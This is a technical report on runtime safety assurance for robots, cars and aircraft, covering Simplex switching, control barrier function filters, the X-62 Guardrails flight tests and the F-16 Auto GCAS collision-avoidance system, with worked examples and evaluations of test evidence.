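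A timer is simpler but can leave the backup controller in charge for much longer than necessary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering controller for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. The slowest recovery in the safety analysis took 12.45 seconds, so the backup controller kept control for at least that long after every takeover, even though the robot was probably back on the path much sooner in many cases.

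### What the backup controller costs

The same robot shows how much performance a backup controller can take away. Jäger and colleagues trained one neural network properly and stopped training another early so that it would drive badly. The backup controller was a standard steering method with a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s. To find its safe region, they simulated nearly 1.2 million recoveries from different starting positions on random paths. They then compared eight controllers on two simulated tracks, with 30 runs for each combination. These are some of the results on a square track with sharp corners:

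| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Well-trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Well-trained network with backup | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Badly trained network alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Badly trained network with backup | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Backup controller alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |

Simplex kept both networks within the 1 m limit, which each had exceeded when driving alone. But the backup controller on its own (last row) was just as fast as the well-trained network with a backup and stayed closer to the path, so there was no reason to use the network on this track. On a gently curving track, where the well-trained network rarely if ever needed the backup, the combination was 9% faster than the backup controller alone. A Simplex system is therefore worthwhile only if the primary controller is good enough to stay in control most of the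 time.

The margin of safety was also smaller than the analysis had predicted. Based on the 1.2 million simulations, the robot should have stayed within 0.68 m of the path after a takeover, but it reached 0.94 m. The random paths in the analysis had not included corners as sharp as those on the track.

Nesti and colleagues used a cruder safe set for their rover, which drove down a corridor using laser distance measurements. They set three zones by experiment. The outer two capped the speed at 1.5 and 1 m/s, and the innermost triggered a stop. The rover stopped in time when they drove it at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, and when somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the zones slowed the rover where necessary and it finished the course. These were individual demonstration runs, so they don't give a failure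 rate.

### Safe regions that depend on the situation

A single precomputed safe set has to cover the worst situation the vehicle might meet. For a robot following a path, this could be a sharp left or right bend, so the backup controller intervenes to guard against such bends even when the path ahead is straight.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) addressed this by computing a separate safe region for each narrow range of path curvature. During the drive, the monitor looks up the curvatures on the next stretch of path and requires the robot to be inside only the safe regions for those curvatures. Computing the regions beforehand took about 100 minutes per backup controller. On the robot, the check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond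 cycle.

The system also used two backup controllers. The slow controller could recover from further away, and the fast one got the robot back to the path sooner. The system could begin a recovery with the slow controller and then switch to the fast one. It gave control back when the robot entered a small region around the path, rather than after a set time. In simulation, the average recovery took about 2.5 seconds.

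The researchers first ran tests in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. In each run, they reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. Over four sets of 1,000 runs, the robot never went more than 0.98 m from the path, although the monitor looked only one cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. They then moved to a more detailed simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally to a real robot.

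| How far ahead the monitor looked | Worst deviation, detailed simulation | Worst deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In theory, the method kept every run within 1 m, but the real robot strayed more than 11 m. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor response time, so the backup controller took over too late. Looking further ahead compensated for these errors by making the backup controller take over earlier. With a half-second look-ahead, violations occurred only when the system could use both backup controllers, even though having both enlarged the safe region in theory.

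Only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept the robot within the limit in every set-up. The researchers found this value by trial, so the proof does not establish that it is enough. The backup controller took over 70 times at this setting without a violation. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because even if 4% of takeovers failed, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing 70 successes in a row.

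The wall example shows why the model matters. The monitor would let a vehicle enter the braking zone at x = −8 and 4 m/s, but if a wet floor makes the brakes 20% weaker than the model assumes, the vehicle hits the wall at 1.8 m/s. Engineers can plan for the weakest plausible brakes, but they have to know how weak the brakes could get, and the vehicle has to drive more slowly even when the floor is dry.

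### Monitoring a whole mission

A delivery car can avoid every collision and still fail its mission, for instance by skipping a required stop or using so much fuel on a detour that it can't finish. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends runtime assurance to such failures. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. The car then falls back to keeping its lane and slowing down.

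Tests in a highway simulator compared the mission monitor with an ordinary Simplex monitor and with no runtime assurance when high-level commands were corrupted. Some corrupted commands skipped a checkpoint, some sent the car into a restricted area and others wasted its remaining fuel. Each method was tested in 108 runs. The car completed 44% of its missions without runtime assurance. It also completed 44% with the Simplex monitor, which checked only driving safety and detected none of the mission faults. With the mission monitor, the car completed 73% of its missions, and the rate of entering restricted areas fell from 31% to 15%.

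The zero for ordinary Simplex was inevitable because its monitor had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. The mission monitor also checked for exactly the kinds of fault that the researchers had injected. The comparison therefore shows that a monitor needs information about the mission's requirements, but it doesn't show how well the mission monitor would handle kinds of fault that nobody had specified in advance.

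How far ahead the monitor looked also mattered. With a look-ahead of one step, the car completed 52% of its missions and used the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72% and used the fallback about 5 times. Looking more than four steps ahead made almost no further difference. In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This erratic pattern suggests a small sample.

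Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs in which their method failed. The fallback activated in all 30 but was not enough, and in 24 of them the car also broke a driving-safety limit. Late or missed detection contributed to only 9. In the model from the start of this report, detection was mostly adequate and recovery was the weak term. Slowing down in a lane is a reasonable response to a car ahead, but it doesn't help the car recover from missing a checkpoint.

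### Bad estimates, late switches and situations with no way out

The monitor uses estimates of where the vehicle and the obstacles are. If the estimated distance to the wall is 8 m but the true distance is 7 m, a vehicle at 4 m/s brakes exactly when the rule requires and still hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about pedestrians. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the car can hit that person even if every later step is logically correct.

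A backup controller gives little protection against faulty sensor data if it uses the same data as the main controller. Nesti and colleagues chose to use laser measurements, which measure distance better, instead of camera images in the safety part of their rover. But the neural network also steered using those laser measurements, so a bad reading could have caused errors in both controllers at once. Simple checks can catch a sensor that stops reporting or gives an impossible value, but they are much less useful against a wrong reading that looks plausible.

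Switching even slightly late can cause a crash. In the earlier example of the broken controller that accelerates from rest at x = −8, if the backup controller takes over a tenth of a second late, the vehicle is only 29 cm further on, but it hits the wall at 1.1 m/s instead of stopping. The monitor should therefore check the state the vehicle is about to enter, not its current state. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out of their pendulum system because the processor had little spare computing time. They argued that their estimated safe set was small enough to leave room for error, and late switching never caused a failure in their tests. They still advise other designers to take the risk into account.

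Sometimes no safe manoeuvre exists. A vehicle inside the safe set is guaranteed to be able to stay there only if the limits don't suddenly change. When a child runs out between parked cars, the safe set shrinks instantly, which may leave the car outside it. The backup controller can then only reduce the damage, usually by braking as hard as possible. Designers can lower the risk by assuming that a child might appear from behind any parked car. In the wall example, this means treating every blind spot as a wall, but a car that did this on a busy street would barely move.

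Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If each limit has its own monitor and backup controller, a common approach is to deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. The aircraft pulls up and may cross the fence. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop, and such a manoeuvre may not exist.

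## Filters that modify or blend an unsafe command

A Simplex monitor either passes the primary controller's command unchanged or replaces it completely, and the replacement can startle people on board. The X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments, has a protection system of this kind that dates from the late 1990s. It monitors over 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. When the aircraft nears one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that the trips protect the aircraft very well but can be "disconcerting", because at first things still seem to be going wrong.

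When a safety switch trips, it also ends whatever the aircraft was doing. That hardly matters if the aircraft rarely gets near a limit, but a fighter pilot may want to fly just above a minimum altitude for several minutes. Designers therefore often use a filter instead of a switch. A filter changes the command only as much as safety requires, so the primary controller can keep working close to the limit.

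### The control barrier function filter

The standard filter uses a control barrier function. This is a function h of the vehicle's state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖²

subject to ∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −α(h)

The first line picks the command closest to what the primary controller wanted. The second line rules out commands that would bring the vehicle towards the edge of the safe set too quickly. The vehicle driving at a wall from the previous section has simple values for all the symbols:

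| Symbol | Meaning | In the wall example |
|---|---|---|
| u | The command that reaches the motors | Acceleration, from −1 to 1 m/s² |
| u_desired | The primary controller's command | 1 m/s² (full acceleration) |
| f | How the state changes without any command | Position changes at speed v |
| g | How a command changes the state | It changes speed directly, but not position |
| h | The safety function | −2x − v² |
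| ∇h | How h responds to a small change in each part of the state | −2 for position, −2v for speed |
| α | A rising function, with α(0) = 0, that limits how fast h may fall | α(h) = h |

The expression ∇h · (f + gu) is the rate at which h changes over time. For the wall it equals −2v(1 + u), which is zero under full braking and negative under any weaker braking.

At the edge of the safe set, h and α(h) are both 0, so h cannot fall under the condition. Further inside, h may fall, but the maximum rate shrinks as h does. With α(h) = h, h can lose at most about 63% of its value each second, so it can approach zero but never become negative. The vehicle therefore stays in the safe set whatever the primary controller commands, provided that the model is right and some available command always satisfies the condition.

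In the wall example, the condition rearranges to u ≤ h/(2v) − 1. These are the limits at x = −8:

| Speed | h | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 12 | 1 m/s² (no change) |
| 3 m/s | 7 | 0.17 m/s² |
| 3.5 m/s | 3.75 | −0.46 m/s² |
| 4 m/s | 0 | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

Suppose again that a broken primary controller commands full acceleration from rest at x = −8. The Simplex vehicle accelerates for 4 m, reaches 2.8 m/s and then brakes as hard as it can. The filter starts to reduce the acceleration after 2 m, at 2 m/s. The filtered vehicle peaks at about 2.2 m/s and then slows gradually, never using more than about 78% of its braking power. Its passengers get a much gentler ride and lose almost no time, since they are about 20 cm from the wall and still creeping forward when the Simplex vehicle stops there after 5.7 seconds.

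The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α(h) = h, it starts to limit full acceleration at x = −8 once the vehicle reaches 2.5 m/s. With α(h) = 5h, it does not act until 3.6 m/s and then has to brake more sharply. Hobbs and colleagues compared switching with filtering on the same wall problem and found the filter slightly more conservative because of the α term.

It is easy to pick a function h that doesn't work. The most obvious choice, the distance to the wall (h = −x), fails because a command changes the vehicle's speed and not its position, so u drops out of the condition and the filter has nothing to adjust. An h that assumes better brakes than the vehicle has can also fail. At x = −8 and 3.8 m/s, the filter in the example requires braking at about 0.79 m/s². If the brakes can manage only 0.5 m/s², no available command satisfies the condition, and the optimisation problem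 has no solution.

### Safe states from a simulated backup manoeuvre

Most aircraft have no simple formula like −2x − v² that takes their physical limits into account. The backup-set method gets a suitable h from the same simulated backup manoeuvre that a Simplex monitor can use, which must break no limit and end in the backup set. A filter needs to know how much room is left as well as whether the manoeuvre would succeed. The computer therefore calculates two margins, and the smaller one becomes the new h:

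h = min(smallest margin to any limit during the manoeuvre, margin inside the backup set at the end)

In the wall example, a vehicle at x = −8 and 3 m/s would stop 3.5 m short of the wall, so the first margin is 3.5. At 4 m/s, the margin would be 0. The real brakes can always achieve the result because the simulation modeled them.

The drawback of the standard filter is that it takes a lot of computation. It needs ∇h, so the computer has to work out how a small change in each part of the starting state would shift the end of the manoeuvre. For a model with n variables, this means solving n + n² differential equations at every step. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, count 72 equations for an aircraft model with eight variables. They add that certification rules may not allow an aircraft to solve large optimisation problems in flight.

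### Blending the two commands

A blended filter avoids both the extra equations and the optimisation. It mixes the primary controller's command with the backup controller's:

u = (1 − λ) u_desired + λ u_backup

λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

The weight λ is 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup controller has full control, and falls towards 0 further inside. The designer chooses β, which sets how quickly λ falls. The third column below shows the result for the wall vehicle with β = 1, when the primary controller commands 1 m/s² and the backup controller commands −1 m/s².

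| h | λ with β = 1 | Mixed command | λ with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 m/s² | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | −0.21 m/s² | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 m/s² | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.73 m/s² | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 m/s² | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.99 m/s² | under 0.0001 |

The safety argument depends only on the first row. Once h reaches 0, the vehicle is following the backup manoeuvre, which was already found safe in simulation. The mixed command also stays within the motors' limits as long as both original commands do.

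However, the mixture can be worse than either command alone. If a pilot turns left to avoid a restricted area and the backup manoeuvre turns right, an equal mixture sends the aircraft straight towards the area. The aircraft remains safe because λ rises as it gets closer, until the right turn dominates, but the filter has made a good left turn worse. The optimisation filter would have left that turn unchanged if it met the condition. The blended filter cannot do this because λ depends on the aircraft's state, not on the pilot's command.

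Blending can also make a vehicle oscillate. With β = 1, the two commands to the wall vehicle cancel out when λ is 0.5, which for a stationary vehicle happens 0.69 m from the wall. The blended command pushes the vehicle away from the wall when it is closer than this and toward the wall when it is farther away, so the vehicle moves like a weight on a spring with very little damping. van Wijk and colleagues simulated this case and saw the oscillation at the boundary.

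### The Guardrails flights

In September 2024, a blended filter called Guardrails flew on the X-62. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, believe this was the first flight of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They had previously tried the method on a quadrotor drone, which stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a geofence.

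The X-62 made five flights between September 9 and 20, covering 14 test points. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. Guardrails adjusted the pilot's commands for roll rate and load factor (the g-force pressing the pilot into the seat) before they reached the flight controls.

The simulation inside Guardrails used a model with eight variables: three angles, three position coordinates, roll rate and load factor. The model treated the aircraft as a single point, ignored wind and did not predict airspeed. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction was shorter. It could keep the aircraft from crossing the floor, the ceiling or the geofence, because it turned the aircraft away from the fence without climbing or descending. The developers tuned the manoeuvre in simulation and asked pilots how it felt.

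The tests became gradually harder:

- **Load factor.** The limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand much more. Guardrails did not use blending here. It simply cut off any command outside the limits.
- **Altitude.** The floor was 18,700 ft and the ceiling 22,700 ft. The pilot started just under 21,000 ft, tried for a while to climb through the ceiling and then tried to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed between them.
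- **Geofence.** The pilot flew straight at the fence. Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. For about 25 seconds, the pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the restricted side, and Guardrails held the aircraft on its path.
- **Geofence and floor.** The pilot dived at about five degrees so that the aircraft would reach the fence and the floor at nearly the same time. Guardrails banked to about 60 degrees and raised the nose. The pilot ended the test by overriding the system.
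- **All the limits together.** In one test, the pilot tried to turn into the fence, flew away, and then came back for a second attempt while descending to the floor. In another, the pilot made repeated attempts over ten minutes. The aircraft crossed neither the fence nor the floor.

For the fence, Guardrails converted distance into a measure of time to collision. This makes sense because 2 km gives an aircraft 10 seconds to react at 200 m/s and 20 seconds at 100 m/s.

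The combined tests were demanding because turning away from the fence and staying above the floor both draw on the same lift. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, so a 60-degree bank needs 2 g and a 75-degree bank needs 3.9 g. In the first combined test, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees, which left almost no lift for pulling up from the floor under the 4 g limit. If the aircraft had arrived lower or faster, it might not have been able to both avoid the fence and stay above the floor.

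### What went wrong in the successful tests

Singletary and colleagues report a "100% success rate" on the 14 test points. That fits the fence and altitude results, but the load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft overshot because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the simple delay in the model.

Overshooting a 4 g limit by a fraction of a g is harmless in an F-16, which can turn at nearly 9 g, but it would matter much more if the limit were the most the wings could bear. A designer could prevent the overshoot by clipping commands at a slightly lower value, such as 3.7 g, or by predicting and controlling the measured load. Guardrails only clipped the commands in this case, so the overshoots are evidence against clipping, not against blending.

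In the altitude test, the aircraft bobbed mildly up and down for about 50 seconds while the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. As in the wall example, the blending weight λ kept rising and falling, so control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup controller. Guardrails also started to intervene quite far above the floor. A pilot with a good reason to fly there would have experienced this as a nuisance activation.

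The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails had no limit on airspeed and no equation to predict it, so it could not have prevented this. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

These results are good for a first trial on a full-size jet, particularly since the pilot was trying to defeat the system. But 14 test points are far too few to establish a low failure rate. All of them also used stationary limits in airspace the developers knew in advance.

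### How much authority the pilot keeps

Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing with a stronger backup manoeuvre, or by making λ rise more sharply close to the limit so that the backup controller flew almost alone. They decided against both because they wanted the pilot to keep enough authority near the limit.

Suppose the aircraft is flying level near the floor with λ = 0.9. The backup controller commands 1 g, which keeps it level, and the pilot pushes the stick forward to ask for 0 g. The mixture is 0.9 g, so the aircraft starts to sink slowly. The pilot still has some influence, but as the aircraft gets closer to the floor, λ rises and the backup controller counteracts the pilot's command more strongly.

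There is a good argument for accepting some bobbing so that the pilot keeps some control at the edge of the permitted airspace. Guardrails could not detect other aircraft, so the pilot might have needed to dodge one there. Sudden loss of control is also what makes safety trips unpleasant. But the pilot might be disoriented, and then any control they keep could let their error through. The right balance depends on whether the pilot is more likely to need to dodge an aircraft or to be disoriented, and the flights did not measure how likely either was.

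The pilot's share of control also varied between tests. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. While the pilot tried to roll into the geofence, λ was close to 1 and the stick had almost no effect. The pilot could still disengage the whole system, as the pilot did in the fence-and-floor test.

Van Wijk and colleagues propose a filter that reduces the bobbing without giving the backup controller more control than it needs. It still mixes two commands, but at each moment it calculates the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier condition. For the wall vehicle at x = −8 and 3 m/s, λ is 0.42, and the mixed command is 0.17 m/s², the same acceleration that the standard filter allows. If the primary controller's command is already acceptable, λ is 0.

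A formula gives this λ directly, and the method needs 24 differential equations for the aircraft model instead of 72. In a simulation at 200 m/s, the original blended filter made the aircraft rock from side to side along a geofence, while the new one followed the fence smoothly. Its disadvantage compared with the full optimisation is that it applies the same λ to every command. If the pilot is correctly pulling up from the floor while wrongly rolling towards the fence, the filter weakens both commands. The result comes only from simulation, with the same simple model that did not predict the load overshoots in flight.

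A filter can also protect the pilot from the automation. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, consider an aircraft in which software adds a command to the pilot's. Their filter changes only the software's command. It can always find an acceptable one, because setting the software's command to zero satisfies every condition and leaves only the pilot's command.

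Some systems of this kind adjust the amount of assistance to the pilot's workload, which Uzun and Yildiz calculate from how far and how fast the pilot moves the controls. Faulty assistance raises the measured workload because the pilot has to counteract it. If the acceptable workload range adapts to recent measurements, it comes to include this higher workload, and the system allows the faulty assistance to continue. Uzun and Yildiz instead base the range on a model of the same flight without any assistance. In simulations of an F-16 following pitch commands, this prevented the range from drifting under four severe kinds of faulty assistance.

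Guardrails treats the pilot as the possible source of error and trusts the backup manoeuvre, while Uzun and Yildiz trust the pilot and treat the assistance as the possible source of error. Their proof assumes a well-trained pilot who can fly the aircraft stably without help. If the pilot has passed out, switching off the assistance is probably the worst thing their filter could do. A team in which either member might fail needs a way to tell which one has, and neither filter provides it.

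### Filters and AI pilots

In every Guardrails flight, the system supervised a human pilot. Singletary and colleagues also intend it for AI pilots, but the mathematics requires that a tiny change in the aircraft's state cause only a small change in the pilot's command. Software that picks from a list of manoeuvres can violate this requirement by jumping from a hard left turn to a hard right one.

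An AI pilot could also expose errors in the model that a human would not. People can reverse a stick only a few times a second, but software can do it far more often, and the simple model of the controls is likely to be least accurate during fast reversals. An AI pilot trained without the filter might also react badly when the aircraft stops following its commands. A human who had never flown with Guardrails might be surprised too, but the test pilot knew it was there and was trying to trigger it.

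These differences are becoming more important as AI pilots fly more. In July 2026, DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a human on the loop. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that AI agents on the X-62 used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target in April 2026. A parallel programme that month tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. Kohler does not explain how the rules worked or how often they intervened, so it is unclear whether they included a filter like Guardrails.

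## Automatic collision avoidance and the cost of a wrong override

A machine that takes control from a pilot needs a way to detect whether the pilot has made a mistake. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting across its F-16 fleet in 2014, does this mainly by waiting to take over until after an alert pilot would have pulled up. A pilot who is still diving by then is probably unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else.

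Auto GCAS addresses crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that these crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Before Auto GCAS, engineers had added six different warning systems to the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. The warnings often came so early that annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off, and pilots who had passed out could not respond to them.

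### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation (which tracks the aircraft's motion from onboard sensors) locate the aircraft on this map. The computer scans the ground ahead and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points. It also continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately.

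When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, including a safety buffer, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. It keeps pulling until the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can pull harder during the recovery. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered at a higher altitude than the autopilot would have alone.

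A fixed minimum altitude would work badly for an aircraft this fast. In a 45-degree dive at a steady 200 m/s, the aircraft loses about 290 m (950 ft) of height during a 5 g pull-up. At 300 m/s, it loses about 650 m (2,130 ft), and more if it must first roll upright. An altitude limit safe for the faster dive would interrupt the slower one far too early.

### The save of May 2016

On May 5, 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at more than 8 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than 10 seconds. The altitudes below come from Hobbs and colleagues, except the last, which is from Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*.

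| Approximate altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Over 17,000 ft | The student passes out |
| 12,500 ft | The instructor, in another F-16, radios the student to recover |
| 11,000 ft | An altitude warning sounds in the cockpit, and the instructor calls again |
| 9,000 ft | The instructor calls a third time, and Auto GCAS takes over at about the same moment |
| 8,000 ft | A "pull up" warning sounds |
| Under 4,400 ft | The aircraft reaches its lowest point |

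These altitudes are probably measured from sea level, since Hobbs and colleagues report that the recovery occurred less than 3,000 ft above the ground. The aircraft lost an average of at least 900 ft per second, so the instructor's three calls took only about four seconds.

The student woke to the instructor's voice, was confused for about a second and then pulled back on the stick. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery by then. The student and the system therefore both contributed to the final altitude. Nobody can be sure what the student would have managed alone, but the aircraft would have lost another 900 ft during a second of disorientation.

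### Why preventing collisions came third

The developers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the mission, and only then to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order, which seems backwards for a collision avoidance system, was critical to its acceptance.

"Do no harm" means, for example, that the manoeuvre must not make the aircraft uncontrollable or exceed what the pilot's body can stand. The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. "Do not interfere" means that pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fly in close formation and land without the autopilot taking over.

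Each of these exclusions leaves some pilots without help. In December 2014, an F-16 pilot died after becoming disoriented on a landing approach in the Middle East. Another pilot, whom Auto GCAS had saved, thought it might have prevented the crash, but the rule about landings could have stopped it from acting.

The second requirement also determines how late the system acts. Engineers measured this by "time available", the time left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their timing and their anxiety. From these results, the engineers concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available.

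Auto GCAS activates even later. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said the team designed it to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available. An aircraft descending at 900 ft per second drops 225 ft in 0.25 seconds. If the terrain map or the predicted path is wrong by more than this distance plus the built-in buffer, the aircraft hits the ground. An earlier recovery would tolerate larger errors, but it would also interrupt more pilots who had the dive under control.

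A rough calculation shows why the developers cared so much about those interruptions. Suppose that 600 F-16s each fly 200 hours a year, and that Auto GCAS saves 1.3 aircraft a year, which is close to its actual record. If it also activated wrongly once every 10,000 hours, there would be 12 false recoveries a year, or about nine for every aircraft saved. Suppose that one in a hundred false recoveries destroyed an aircraft, perhaps by pulling it up into another one. Every eight years, the system would then destroy about one aircraft and save about 11.

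On these numbers, the direct harm from false recoveries is much smaller than the benefit. The greater danger is that pilots would switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough. If the risk of a crash were the same throughout, a system that could prevent 98% of crashes but was on for only 70% of flying time would prevent about 69% of them, while one that could prevent only 90% but was on for 98% of the time would prevent 88%. Designers can therefore be right to put non-interference ahead of collision prevention even if their only goal is to prevent collisions.

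### Confirmed saves and the 98% claim

The Air Force Research Laboratory's latest dated count is in the 2023 paper by Hobbs and Li, who credit Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave the same numbers as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Either there were no more F-16 saves in those three years, or the company has not updated its figure.

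Other published counts are lower, probably because they are older. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* lists 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, the latest in July 2020. The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

People also disagree about what counts as a save. The F-22 fighter has a simpler version of Auto GCAS, which uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin, following guidance from a Defense Department safety office, counted one. In one of the disputed cases, from 2016, the system only sounded a warning, and the disoriented pilot recovered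 without automatic help. The warning may well have saved the pilot, but this case does not show that the automatic manoeuvre works.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that engineers designed Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents. The figure therefore describes how the system should perform against past crashes, not a success rate measured in service.

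A list of saves cannot confirm the 98%, because it leaves out the times when the system was on and failed. Even 12 saves with no failures would be weak evidence, because a system that prevented only 78% of crashes would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, which is stronger evidence that the manoeuvre itself works. However, test crews choose their conditions, which may not match those in which a pilot loses consciousness.

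Still, Auto GCAS has saved more lives than the Air Force expected. In 2016, the forecast was 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, and the system had passed that number by 2023.

### Crashes that Auto GCAS did not prevent

Many pilots have crashed in aircraft that did not yet have the system. Two F-16 pilots died in the last two months of 2014, when the US Air Force had just begun to install it. By 2022, about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had it. After one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up work on fitting the system, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). New flight-control software for the F-16Vs reached testing in July.

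A fatal crash in Nevada in April 2018 shows how little time there can be to recover an aircraft. A pilot from the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, passed out during a descending half-loop. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the F-16 was then descending at 38,500 ft per minute, and no safe recovery from that dive was possible below 2,300 ft above the ground.

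Based on the recorded altitudes, the aircraft was about 3,500 ft above the ground when the pilot stopped controlling it, so a recovery had to start within roughly two seconds. The pilot began to respond about one second before impact. This crash is evidence against Auto GCAS only if the system was installed and switched on, which is not clear.

Auto GCAS also does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. The Air Force Research Laboratory has tested a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. It needs a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft, and the lack of a suitable one delayed its introduction.

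### Why pilots leave it on

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the display that showed when it was about to act, and its manoeuvre, which resembled what they had been trained to do.

The fifteen test pilots had seen the system work many times, so they are not typical users. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* surveyed 142 ordinary F-16 pilots shortly after the system entered service. The results supported a model that relates pilots' use of the system to whether they find it useful and easy to use. Neither kind of study directly measures how often pilots switch the system off on real missions.

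Several other design choices affect whether pilots keep using it:

- **Override.** The pilot can interrupt a recovery. This protects against a mistaken activation, but a disoriented pilot could also interrupt a correct one. An unconscious pilot cannot, so the override costs nothing in the cases where the person needs most help.
- **Off switch.** Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn the system off made pilots trust it more. A pilot who has turned it off cannot turn it back on after passing out, so the switch works best if pilots rarely want to use it.
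- **Adjustable risk.** The normal mode has safety buffers that suit most flying. A second mode, called "min", shrinks them for low-level flight. It gives less protection, but a pilot who finds the normal mode annoying has an alternative to switching everything off.
- **Transparency.** Two arrow shapes on the pilot's display move towards each other as a recovery gets closer, and meet when it is due. The system also notifies the pilot when a recovery starts and ends.

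Because the arrows show accurately how close the aircraft is to the last safe moment, a pilot might use them to fly lower or dive later than before. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much could treat it as a combat tool. This would undermine the design, which assumes that people will fly as they did before they had the system. More close calls could also produce more "saves" without making anyone safer.

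The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way. An unnecessary reopening delays passengers by a few seconds, and they cannot switch the sensor off.

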